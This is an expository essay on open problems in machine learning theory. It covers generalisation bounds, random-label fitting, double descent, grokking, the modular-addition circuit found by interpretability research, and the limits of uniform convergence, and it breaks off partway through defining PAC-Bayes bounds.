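# Generalisation and Interpretability as Open Problems in Machine Learning Theory

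## What a theory of generalisation and interpretability would have to explain

Neural networks are the mathematical functions behind image classifiers, chatbots and most other current artificial intelligence. Machine learning theory has no agreed account of why they generalise, meaning why they predict well on data they were not trained on. It also has no agreed account of when to trust interpretability, the practice of working out what a trained network computes internally.

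A network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and applies a simple nonlinear operation to the result. The output of the last layer is the prediction. Training usually starts from random parameters and adjusts them to reduce the training loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the right answers on the training examples. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change with each parameter, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. Each step replaces θ by θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the full list of parameters, L is the training loss and η is the step size.

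Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list what goes into a trained network (architecture, data, task and update rule) and point out that a researcher can record every intermediate value along the way. They attribute the difficulty of explaining these networks to complexity. The known parts interact nonlinearly in very many dimensions, and nobody has a simple description of natural data such as photographs or English prose.

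### The terms of the generalisation problem

A network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs has a training error, the fraction of the training photographs it gets wrong, and a population risk, its expected error on a new photograph from the same source. Researchers cannot compute the population risk exactly, so they estimate it by the test error, the fraction the network gets wrong among photographs kept out of training. The generalisation gap is population risk minus training error, so a network with 1% training error and 6% population risk has a gap of five percentage points. The hypothesis class is the set of all functions that training could in principle return. For a fixed architecture, each setting of the parameters gives one function, though some settings give the same function.

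The generalisation gap, as defined above, covers only new data from the same source as the training data. It therefore leaves out losses caused by distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it is later used on. Even a small shift can make a model perform worse. Windows on Theory's *Puzzles of modern machine learning*, a 2019 blog essay by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, describes an experiment in which Recht and colleagues made a new test set very similar to that of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Networks trained on the original ImageNet did significantly worse on the new pictures, although the networks that did better on the old test set mostly also did better on the new one.

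Many modern networks are overparameterised, meaning that they have enough parameters to fit the training data perfectly whatever the labels. Many different functions therefore fit the data equally well, and Barak's essay shows how badly some of them can generalise. Suppose an architecture can fit 20n arbitrary labels, and there are n real training photographs. A network fitted to these and to 19n more photographs whose labels have been flipped would make no mistakes on the real training set but do worse than chance on new photographs. Ordinary training does not return this network, even though it fits the real training set perfectly. A learning method's tendency to pick some functions over others that fit the data equally well is its inductive bias, and much of the generalisation problem is to describe that bias.

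### The simplest guarantee, and where it gives out

If someone chooses a function before seeing any data, its mistakes on n independent examples behave like n tosses of a biased coin. Hoeffding's inequality then implies that the training error falls more than ε below the population risk with probability at most exp(−2nε²). This argument doesn't apply to a trained function, because training uses the data to choose the function, and a search through enough functions will find some that have low training error by luck.

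The repair is to allow for every function at once. If the class H contains |H| functions, the chance that at least one of them misleads by more than ε is at most |H| times the chance for a single one. Setting |H|·exp(−2nε²) equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives the guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in H satisfies

gap ≤ √[ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ]

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves the two-sided version, which also limits how far the training error can overstate the risk and adds ln 2 under the square root. The theorem assumes that the examples are independent, that training and later use draw on the same distribution, and that the hypothesis class does not depend on the sample, but it assumes nothing about the architecture or gradient descent.

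Computers store each parameter of a neural network in a fixed number of bits, so every network trained in practice belongs to a finite class, as *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) points out. The formula therefore applies to these networks, even though their parameters are real numbers on paper. For a network with one million 32-bit parameters and n = 50,000 training examples, the class has at most 2 to the power 32,000,000 members, so ln|H| is about 22.2 million. With δ = 0.05, the other term is about 3, which is negligible. Dividing by 2n = 100,000 gives roughly 222, and the square root of that is about 14.9.

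Error rates lie between 0% and 100%, so the gap cannot exceed 100%. The theorem proves only that it is below 1,490%. Such a bound is called vacuous, meaning that its upper limit on error is no lower than the error rate of guessing.

Storing each parameter in a single bit would still give a bound of 2.6, which is too large to be useful. At 32 bits per parameter, 50,000 examples guarantee a gap below 0.1 only for networks with at most 44 parameters, and a network with a million parameters would need about 1.1 billion examples for the same guarantee. Zhao notes that even if functions that label the sample identically are counted as one, the bound is useful only when there are at least about as many examples as parameters.

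The flipped-label network belongs to the hypothesis class and has zero training error, but its population risk is above one half. Any bound on the generalisation gap that holds for every function in the class must also hold for this network, so the bound cannot be below one half. A useful bound has to distinguish the functions that training finds from the others it could have found.

### The terms of interpretability

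Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Researchers work from activations, the numbers that the network's units produce for a particular input. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a neuron (a single unit) whose activation is large whenever the current word is "blue" and near zero otherwise. If changing that activation also shifts the model's output towards or away from blue things, they would conclude that the neuron corresponds to the concept of blue.

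A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as blueness, a curve in an image, or the warm tone of a film review. Features often don't correspond to individual neurons. Barez and colleagues report that single neurons often respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts, and they attribute this partly to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not perpendicular.

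A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on activations to find out what information they hold. To look for refusal, for example, a researcher collects prompts, labels each by whether the model refused or complied, and fits a logistic regression to predict the label from one layer's activations. High accuracy shows that refusal is decodable from that layer. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that it does not show whether the layer helps produce refusals, since an earlier layer might cause both the refusals and the activations that predict them.

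A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained without labels, that rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many entries. Given the activations at the word "bank" in a sentence about mortgages, an SAE might use thirty entries out of tens of thousands, one of which is active mainly in text about financial institutions. Whoever reads the texts on which the entry is active supplies that description, which plays no part in the SAE's training.

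A circuit is a part of a network to which researchers attribute one identifiable computation. In a well-known example, Wang and colleagues (2023) identified a group of interacting attention heads, components that move information between words, behind a language model's ability to continue sentences like "After Anna and Paul sat down, Paul handed a cup to" with "Anna". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to illustrate circuit-level work. The usual evidence for a circuit comes from ablation, in which researchers switch the part off and see whether the behaviour changes.

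### What a settled framework supplies

A settled mathematical framework has defined objects, stated assumptions, quantities its users can measure in advance, and predictions that can fail. Simon and colleagues list seven requirements for the theory they hope for, which they call "learning mechanics", but most of their list depends on these four. The finite-class bound meets all four as long as the class is small. For a 44-parameter network, everything in the formula is known before training starts, and if the gap exceeded 0.1 in a fifth of repeated trials, one of the assumptions would have to be false.

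With a million parameters, the objects are still well defined and the assumptions still explicit. The size of the class is still known beforehand, but it no longer helps predict the generalisation gap. No experiment could contradict the resulting limit of 1,490%, because the gap cannot exceed 100%.

Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that this picture is too gloomy and that decades-old theory already accounts for the supposedly mysterious behaviour. He favours a version of the bound that replaces ln|H| with ln(1/P(h)), where P(h) is a weight assigned to the function h before seeing the data. Equal weights of 1/|H| give the formula above. Unequal weights can favour functions with short descriptions, so that a trained network that compresses to a small file gets a small bound, however large its class. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) used a related approach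 in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* to obtain non-vacuous bounds for models of up to 70 billion parameters.

This explains how a vast hypothesis class can be compatible with a small gap. But one has to train the network before one can measure the file, so the bound can certify the result only after training. It does not derive the file size from the architecture and the data, and Wilson considers it an open question why larger models seem to have a stronger bias towards compressible solutions. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) also proves limitations on every kind of bound that takes the training algorithm into account, for many algorithms and any overparameterised architecture.

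Scaling laws give a cleaner test of whether theory can make predictions. Measured loss falls quite regularly as a power of model size, data and computing power. Engineers rely on the fitted curves, but the exponents come from the fit rather than from theory. According to Simon and colleagues, no framework can robustly derive them in advance across realistic settings. A theory of generalisation ought to be able to do this, and any errors in its predictions would be visible.

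Interpretability is in a worse position, first because researchers disagree about what a feature is. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) observes that "feature" sometimes means a component of the model and sometimes a property of the input. Even definitions that adopt the first meaning conflict. Joshi and colleagues define a feature as any subspace of the representation and treat its meaning as a separate empirical question. Barez and colleagues require a geometric structure that both predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) defines features as directions that encode interpretable concepts. A randomly chosen direction is therefore a feature only under Joshi and colleagues' definition, while a curved surface can be one only under Barez and colleagues' definition.

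Interpretability research is guided by assumptions that are mostly implicit. Simon and colleagues identify four: features correspond to directions, features and circuits are located in particular components, each matters on only a small fraction of inputs, and complex computations are built from simpler ones. Any of these may hold in a given network, but the field has no theory for predicting when.

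Researchers can measure a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error and sparsity, but Joshi and colleagues point out that different dictionaries can do about equally well on both. Researchers therefore cannot tell from good scores whether a dictionary's entries match anything the network uses. They also cannot calculate from the data and architecture which circuits training will produce.

Interpretability can make predictions that fail, since a claim about the blue neuron can turn out false, but it lacks a framework for determining what a claim commits its author to. For example, if a paper calls something "the circuit" for a behaviour and researchers later find a second one, it is unclear whether the paper was wrong. Hu and colleagues find no general logic for deriving formal claims about mechanisms from interpretability results. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues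 judged that roughly half could be read as asserting more than the reported method establishes. They attributed this to young terminology rather than unreliable findings.

### Why the problems are linked

A researcher who explains a network has looked at its activations on some inputs, and usually means the explanation to hold on others too. The explanation is therefore a hypothesis fitted to a sample, and its error on the inputs tested can differ from its expected error on new ones.

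The finite-class bound applies here as it does to networks. Suppose a researcher searches all subsets of a model's 144 attention heads for a circuit that gives the same answers as the full model on 100 prompts. There are 2 to the power 144 candidates, so ln|H| is about 100, and with δ = 0.05 the bound on the gap is about 0.72. The bound therefore allows a circuit that matched the model on all 100 prompts to disagree with it on up to 72% of new ones. If the researcher had chosen the circuit before looking at the prompts, the bound would be 0.12. With 10,000 prompts, the bound for the full search falls to about 0.07.

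Testing more prompts of the same kind does not help with distribution shift, and the inputs people most want explained are often unlike the ones they have. In the refusal example, Joshi and colleagues write that an intervention that restores refusal on the tested prompts does not justify expecting the same on novel jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). Most of the field's successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, according to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, so how far they generalise is largely an open question.

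There is also a dependence in the other direction. The flipped-label network and an ordinary one can agree on every training example, so training error cannot distinguish them. A sound account of what each network computes might distinguish them before any new photographs arrived, provided the account also held for untested photographs.

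## Experiments that classical learning theory did not predict

The flipped-label network described above is hypothetical, but Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained something close to it in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced every label in a standard image dataset with a class drawn at random, then trained ordinary image classifiers on the result with the usual settings. Later experiments that varied network size and training length also contradicted textbook predictions.

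### Training on random labels

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, so guessing gets about 10% right. Zhang and colleagues trained small versions of Inception and AlexNet, two convolutional networks (networks that apply the same small filters all over an image), and some plain fully connected networks. Each had between 1.2 and 1.8 million parameters. These are accuracies in per cent, without regularisation:

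| Network | True labels, training | True labels, test | Random labels, training | Random labels, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 100 | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet | 100 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 100 | 52.39 | 100 | 10.48 |

On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network trained on random labels matched 95.2% of them. It classified 0.11% of new photographs correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Training took longer on random labels than on true ones, but only by a small constant factor. When only some of the CIFAR-10 labels were random, the networks still fitted every training label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

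Regularisation means techniques that discourage overfitting. Zhang and colleagues tested weight decay (which keeps pulling the parameters towards zero), data augmentation (which adds cropped or recoloured copies of the photographs) and dropout (which switches off random units during training). Removing augmentation and weight decay lowered Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.05% to 85.75%. On ImageNet, removing all three lowered it from 77.84% to 59.80%, and restoring augmentation alone raised it to 72.95%. Regularisation also did not reliably stop networks from fitting random labels. With dropout and weight decay, the ImageNet network still fitted 91.18% of the random labels, although AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10.

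*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) shows why the experiment rules out one natural explanation of generalisation, that training can in practice reach only a small class of simple functions. A small class would guarantee a small gap between training error and population risk. Random labels force the population risk to be high, so the training error would also have been high, but it was close to zero.

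The same result shows that several classical bounds are vacuous for these networks. Rademacher complexity measures how well the best function in a class can match random ±1 labels, averaged over many draws of the labels. This complexity is close to its maximum of 1 for a network that can fit any labels. Uniform stability measures how much replacing one training example can change the outcome of training. It does not depend on the labels, so it cannot distinguish the Inception network with 14% test error from the one with 90%.

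Explicit regularisation also fails as the main explanation for generalisation, since the networks predict far better than chance without it. It still helps, as removing it lowers accuracy on ImageNet by 18 points.

But the experiment shows only what these networks can fit, not that they fit true labels in the way they fit random ones. Training on true labels could find a much simpler function than training on random labels does, and a bound like the one Wilson favours could reflect that difference.

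### Double descent

Textbooks draw test error against model size as a U-shaped curve. Small models miss real patterns, large models fit accidental ones, and the best size is in between. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) extended the curve past the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model first fits its training data exactly.

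The simplest model that Belkin and colleagues tested computed N fixed, random wave-like functions of an image and learned one coefficient for each. They trained it on 10,000 MNIST handwritten digits. When N exceeded 10,000, many sets of coefficients fitted the training data perfectly, and they chose the set with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of squares). Test error first followed the U-shaped curve of classical theory. At N = 10,000 the classifier did no better than chance, but as N grew further the error fell again, eventually below the lowest point of the U. Belkin and colleagues called this double descent.

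They also found the same curve in random forests, which average many decision trees, and in networks with one hidden layer. A network trained on 4,000 digits with ten outputs has 40,000 numbers to match, and the peak came at about 40,000 parameters, or some 50 hidden units. They started each network below the threshold from the trained weights of a smaller one to get a clean curve. Without this, the curve was noisier but the peak was still visible.

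Belkin and colleagues attribute the second descent to a decrease in the norm of the model's coefficients. A larger model contains more functions that fit the training data perfectly, including smoother ones with smaller coefficients. In a one-dimensional example with ten data points, increasing the number of random features from 40 to 4,000 reduced the suitably scaled norm from about 695 to about 159 and made the fitted curve visibly smoother.

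In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment with modern architectures. They varied the width of ResNet18, a standard image network, and trained each version for up to 4,000 passes through the data. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, test error peaked near the threshold even with clean labels. On CIFAR-10, it only plateaued with clean labels, but it peaked when they corrupted some of the labels.

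In "Deep Double Descent" (2019), Nakkiran et al. proposed that test error peaks when the effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that a given training procedure can fit with almost no error, is close to the number of training examples. Effective model complexity grows with training time as well as model size, so test error should also rise and fall again during a single long run, and with noisy labels it did. Adding data moves the peak towards larger models, so it can increase the test error of a model that was previously past the peak. Some translation models did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000.

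These results show that a larger model will not necessarily do worse than one that already fits its training data perfectly, and that the first rise in test error is not always a reason to stop training. Test error may still follow a U-curve if complexity is measured by something better than the number of parameters. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) estimates how many parameters a network effectively uses on unseen inputs, and finds that larger networks do not necessarily use more.

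Nakkiran and colleagues' hypothesis is informal. They had no principled way to choose what counts as almost no error (they used 10%) and could not say how wide the critical region is, so the hypothesis makes no firm prediction near the peak.

The double descent peak also matters less in practice than its fame suggests. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a summary of the same work, says the peak appears when researchers use neither early stopping nor regularisation. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), this may be why studies of how language models improve with size generally do not show it.

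### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers (the architecture behind current language models) to fill in tables of arithmetic. Their best-known example is division modulo 97, which works with remainders after dividing by 97. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to learn from the table how the symbols were related. The training set was a random half of the table's 9,312 entries.

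The network got nearly all its training entries right within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising to the held-out half until 100,000 steps, and its accuracy there came close to 100% only after nearly a million. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalisation grokking.

The delay depends strongly on the amount of training data. In a table of permutations of five objects, with 25–30% of the entries in the training set, removing one percentage point of the entries lengthened the median delay by 40–50%. With larger training sets, the two accuracy curves rose closer together. For one operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network did not generalise within the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table.

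At step 1,000 and at step 1,000,000, the network has the same architecture and training data, and almost the same training accuracy. A rule based only on these cannot be used to tell which version generalises. The parameters differ, so a measure computed from them could still distinguish the two versions. Grokking also shows that training can still be useful during a long plateau in test accuracy.

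Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, found that training loss is low whenever the overall size of the weights is large enough, while test loss is low only in a middle range. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit the training data almost at once, but its weights may take a long time to shrink into the range where it generalises. This delay is grokking. They used this finding to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on arithmetic. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, also found it in linear regression. Grokking therefore seems to depend more on how training is set up than on anything special to arithmetic or transformers.

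### The algorithm inside a modular-addition network

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what a network was learning between fitting its training data and generalising. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon fitted these pairs, and generalised to the rest after about 10,000 steps.

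The algorithm treats addition as rotation. On a clock, adding five hours means turning the hand by a fixed angle, and going past twelve takes care of itself. For inputs a and b and candidate answer c, the network does roughly the following:

1. It represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, called the frequency. It does the same for b.
2. It multiplies and combines these to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using identities such as cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
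3. It gives each c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which is exactly 1 when c is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise.
4. It adds up the scores from several frequencies and outputs the c with the highest total.

One frequency would be enough in principle, but the highest-scoring wrong answer would score 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. This network used five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer, which is 16 away from it, scores about 2.6.

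The evidence for this account is unusually strong. Formulas built from the five frequencies explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the scores with the values these formulas gave, test loss fell. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved performance.

Nanda and colleagues then went back through training and measured how well the network did with only the key frequencies and with those frequencies removed. Both measures changed smoothly before test accuracy jumped. The network first memorised the training pairs, then built the rotation algorithm alongside the memorised answers. Finally, weight decay removed the memorised answers, and test accuracy jumped during this last stage, after the general algorithm was in place. A sudden change in test accuracy is therefore not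 evidence of a sudden change inside the network. But they found the key frequencies by studying the finished network, so these measures could not have given advance warning of the jump.

The role of weight decay in grokking is not fully clear, but it is not necessary in every case. Power and colleagues observed grokking without weight decay in their million-step runs, whereas Nanda and colleagues saw none without regularisation. These findings may not conflict, because Nanda and colleagues' main runs lasted only 40,000 steps.

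The task also does not determine which algorithm a network learns, so a researcher who knows that a network adds perfectly must still examine its internals to learn how. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that recurrent networks trained on modular addition also use a handful of frequencies, which suggests that the rotation method is common. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier findings that one-layer fully connected networks use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers in the modular system, that transformers use far fewer, and that changing the training settings can produce a qualitatively different mechanism.

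### Wilson's reply

Wilson argues that random-label fitting and double descent are neither new nor unique to neural networks. His central idea is a soft inductive bias, which favours simple functions without ruling out complex ones.

Wilson's simplest example is a polynomial of degree 150, with a penalty on each coefficient that grows with the power of its term. If the data lie on a straight line, the perfect fit with the smallest penalty is that line. If the data are pure noise, the model uses the high powers to fit the noise exactly. It can therefore fit anything and still generalise when there is a pattern, much as Zhang and colleagues' networks did. Wilson also reports that a Gaussian process, an older statistical method that favours smooth functions, reproduces the result of the experiment with partly random CIFAR-10 labels. It fits every label, and its test performance declines steadily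 as more of the labels are wrong.

Zhang and colleagues had seen something similar. Without regularisation, a kernel method, which is linear in its parameters, fitted the MNIST training labels exactly and had a test error of only 1.2%.

Research on double descent predates the name. Wilson traces it at least to work by Opper and colleagues in 1989, and *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites a paper by Vallet and colleagues from the same year. Wilson leaves out grokking because researchers do not usually present it as a challenge to theories of generalisation.

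Wilson adds that the bound he favours, like related PAC-Bayes-type bounds, already distinguishes true labels from random ones. This answers the claim that the experiments require a new kind of theory, but it leaves open which functions networks prefer. Nobody specified an image classifier's preference the way Wilson specified the polynomial's through its penalty.

Part of networks' ability to generalise may come from the architecture rather than from gradient descent. Wilson cites an experiment in which researchers drew parameters at random until a network fitted its training data. These networks generalised about as well as trained ones. He takes this to mean that good solutions fill far more of the parameter space than bad ones.

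Zhang and colleagues found a counterexample to the idea that a preference for small-norm solutions explains generalisation. Preprocessing the MNIST digits raised the norm of their kernel solution from about 220 to 390 but halved its test error.

### A test on linear regression

Linear regression shows how much of double descent an old method can reproduce. Suppose each of n examples has p independent inputs of variance 1, and the output is a weighted sum of them plus noise of variance σ² = 0.1. The squares of the true weights sum to r² = 1 (the signal), and γ = p/n is the ratio of parameters to examples. When many sets of weights fit equally well, the method takes the one with the smallest norm.

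Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, give the excess error, the expected squared error on a new example beyond the unavoidable noise. When p and n are both large it is close to

σ²γ/(1 − γ) if γ < 1

r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) if γ > 1

| γ | Error from missed signal | Error from fitted noise | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
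| 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 1.0 | 1.09 |
| 1.46 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.025 | 0.825 |

Near γ = 1 the model has just enough parameters to fit the data, and it needs very large weights to match the noise. At γ = 1.1 it does worse than always predicting zero, which has an excess error of 1. With more parameters, smaller weights can fit the same noise, so the error from noise shrinks. But n examples give information about the weights in only n of p directions, so the model misses a growing share of the signal as p grows.

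The error falls a second time, but only to 0.53, when γ is about 1.46, and then rises back towards 1. No overparameterised model in this example comes close to the error of 0.1 at γ = 0.5.

Every input matters here, so adding inputs changes the true function as well as the model size, which complicates comparisons in the table. Holding p at 1,000 and varying the number of examples avoids this problem. The excess error is 0.53 with 684 examples, 1.09 with 909 and 0.1 with 2,000. Extra data raises the error before lowering it, as in Nakkiran and colleagues' translation models. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) is about this effect.

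Much of the peak comes from fitting the training data exactly. Ridge regression penalises the squared weights, so it no longer fits the data exactly. The best penalty reduces the excess error at γ = 1.1 from 1.09 to about 0.31.

Larger models do predict better under other assumptions about the data. Hastie and colleagues analyse a case in which the inputs are noisy readings of a few hidden variables, and the output depends on those variables. Each additional input gives more information about the same hidden variables, and for natural settings the error keeps falling as γ grows.

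Wilson is therefore right that double descent needs no new principle. But an inductive bias towards small weights makes large models better only when it suits the data, and nobody has shown from a description of natural photographs that networks' inductive biases suit them. Hastie and colleagues also limit the comparison between regression and networks to training that barely changes a network's weights. Networks usually learn their own features instead of using their inputs as given, as regression does, and Wilson himself lists this among the things that distinguish networks.

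### Recent work on causes

Explanations of double descent increasingly replace the parameter count with a quantity measured on the trained model. Wilson uses effective dimensionality, which is roughly the number of directions in parameter space that the data determine. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) found that, among models with almost no training loss, effective dimensionality closely tracks test performance even though it is calculated only from training data. In Wilson's account, it rises with model size up to the threshold and then falls, because larger models have more directions in which the parameters can move without affecting the fit. This describes what changes at the peak, but like the compressed file size, effective dimensionality can be calculated only after training.

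*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) examines why gradient descent finds the rotation algorithm, a question about grokking that Nanda and colleagues left open. It analyses two-layer networks and attributes the frequencies they learn to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which random differences at the start of training determine which features grow. It uses the same analysis to explain why the networks memorise first and generalise later. The mathematics is specific to modular addition, a task whose solution is already known.

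In *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, Litman and Guo (2026) offer one account of both phenomena. Training can shift the list of a network's predictions on all its training examples easily in some directions and hardly at all in others. They use "signal channel" for the directions in which training reduced the loss and "reservoir" for the rest. They prove that whatever stays in the reservoir has no effect on predictions for new inputs.

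On this account, double descent happens because label noise moves between the reservoir and the signal channel as models grow past the threshold. Grokking happens when the true pattern starts in the reservoir and moves into the signal channel as the network's internal representations change.

Litman and Guo also derived a change to Adam, a widely used training algorithm, that favours parameters on which the training examples agree, and it made grokking five times faster. This is some evidence for the theory, but weight decay also promotes generalisation on these tasks, and a speed-up alone does not identify the cause. Because the boundary between channel and reservoir depends on the whole course of training, the theory can explain a recorded run but cannot yet predict when grokking will occur from the data and architecture alone.

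## Proved bounds on test error, and why most say little about real networks

The finite-class bound is useless for large networks because it must hold for every function they could compute, including the flipped-label network. Theorists have tried to improve it by counting only the functions that training is likely to return, or by giving simple functions a tighter limit than complicated ones. The first approach can fail completely, even for a linear classifier. The second has produced bounds that guarantee a lower error than random guessing, including for language models with tens of billions of parameters, but most of these bounds apply to an altered copy of the network.

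### Uniform convergence

Write R(h) for the population risk of a function h and R̂(h) for its error on a training set S of n examples. A uniform convergence bound for a class H is a number ε such that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of S,

|R(h) − R̂(h)| ≤ ε for every h in H at once

The trained network is one of the functions in H, so ε limits its generalisation gap however training chose it. The two-sided finite-class bound is the simplest bound of this kind. For infinite classes, theorists replace ln|H| with another measure of the class's size, such as Rademacher complexity.

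Random-label experiments showed that H cannot be the set of all functions an architecture can compute. Researchers usually responded by restricting H to networks with weights like those that training produces, such as weights within a certain distance of their random starting point. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested such bounds on five-layer networks trained on MNIST digits. Test error fell roughly as n^−0.43, where n is the number of training examples. But the weights moved further from their starting point as n grew, and the bounds rose at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, ten times as much data cuts test error by a factor of 2.7 and raises the bounds by a factor of at least 4.8. These networks were trained on one example at a time, and the bounds were better with larger batches.

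### A classifier that generalises although its bound is vacuous

Nagarajan and Kolter then constructed a case in which no choice of H helps. Each input has a signal part and a noise part. The signal is 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise is a list of D independent Gaussian numbers, each with variance 32/D, so its squared length is close to 32.

A linear classifier starts with all its weights at zero and takes one gradient step of size 1, which sets the weights to the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. The signal weights become 2nu, and the noise weights become the sum of the training examples' noise, each multiplied by its label. The classifier predicts +1 if the weighted sum of an input's coordinates is positive and −1 otherwise.

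Suppose n = 1,000 and D = 1,024,000. Multiplying the classifier's output by the true label gives a score that is positive when the prediction is right:

| Input | Score from signal | Score from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | about 4 |
| Training example | 4 | 32, give or take 1 | about 36 |
| Training example with the sign of its noise reversed | 4 | −32, give or take 1 | about −28 |

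The classifier fits its training data perfectly and gets only about 3 in 100,000 new examples wrong. The noise weights contain a copy of each training example's noise, which accounts for the 32, but they have almost nothing in common with the noise in a new example.

Let S′ be the training set S with the sign of the noise reversed in every example and the labels unchanged. The classifier trained on S gets every example in S′ wrong, even though the two datasets are equally likely draws, since Gaussian noise is symmetric.

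This prevents uniform convergence from giving a useful bound. Under the definition, a theorist may discard a set of unlucky datasets with total probability δ, but they must be the same datasets for every function. If δ is at most 1/4, then for at least half of all draws neither S nor S′ is among the discarded datasets. The function trained on such an S belongs to H, so the bound must hold for it on S′. Its error on S′ is 100% although its population risk is nearly zero, so ε must be nearly 1.

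H contains only functions that this algorithm returns on datasets that were not discarded, and nearly all of these functions have tiny population risk. A smaller H would leave out functions that training can return, and the bound would no longer cover them. The general theorem has the same form. For any small a, if D is large enough compared with n, the generalisation gap is at most a and the tightest uniform convergence bound is at least 1 − a.

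Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a wide two-layer network trained to distinguish points on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.1, in 1,000 dimensions. They moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all the moved points, even when there were about 60,000, while its error on random test points kept falling as they added training data. Here the misclassification is an experimental finding, and the rest of the argument is the same as before.

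In these examples, the result rules out every two-sided uniform convergence bound, including bounds that use weight norms, depend on the training algorithm, or set a separate limit for each function. Nagarajan and Kolter show that it also applies to the standard PAC-Bayes bounds described below, although theorists usually state those in only one direction.

The result does not rule out a bound that is one-sided throughout, if someone can find one, or bounds based on how stable training is when one example changes. It also might not apply to training with explicit regularisation. It does not apply to a modified classifier in which the noise weights are set to zero. This classifier has very few parameters and a good bound, and it agrees with the original on almost every new input.

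This is consistent with the textbook theorem that a class is learnable only if uniform convergence holds for it. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence can be necessary for learnability in general and still fail to explain why one algorithm generalises on one distribution.

It is less clear how far the result applies to photographs or text. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks learn a decision boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many tiny fluctuations around the training points. The two-spheres experiment supports this for one artificial task.

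### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") apply to a network that draws its weights at random from some distribution each time it makes a prediction. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, every distribution Q over the weights satisfies

kl( R̂(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ [ KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) ] / (n − 1)

- P, the prior, is a distribution over weights that the researcher fixes before seeing the data. It need not express anyone's beliefs, though a poor choice makes the bound loose.
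- Q, the posterior, is a distribution that the researcher may choose after training in any way at all.
- R̂(Q) and R(Q) are the training error and population risk, averaged over weights from Q.
- KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(w)/P(w)) over weights w from Q. It is zero when Q equals P and grows as Q concentrates on weights that P made unlikely.
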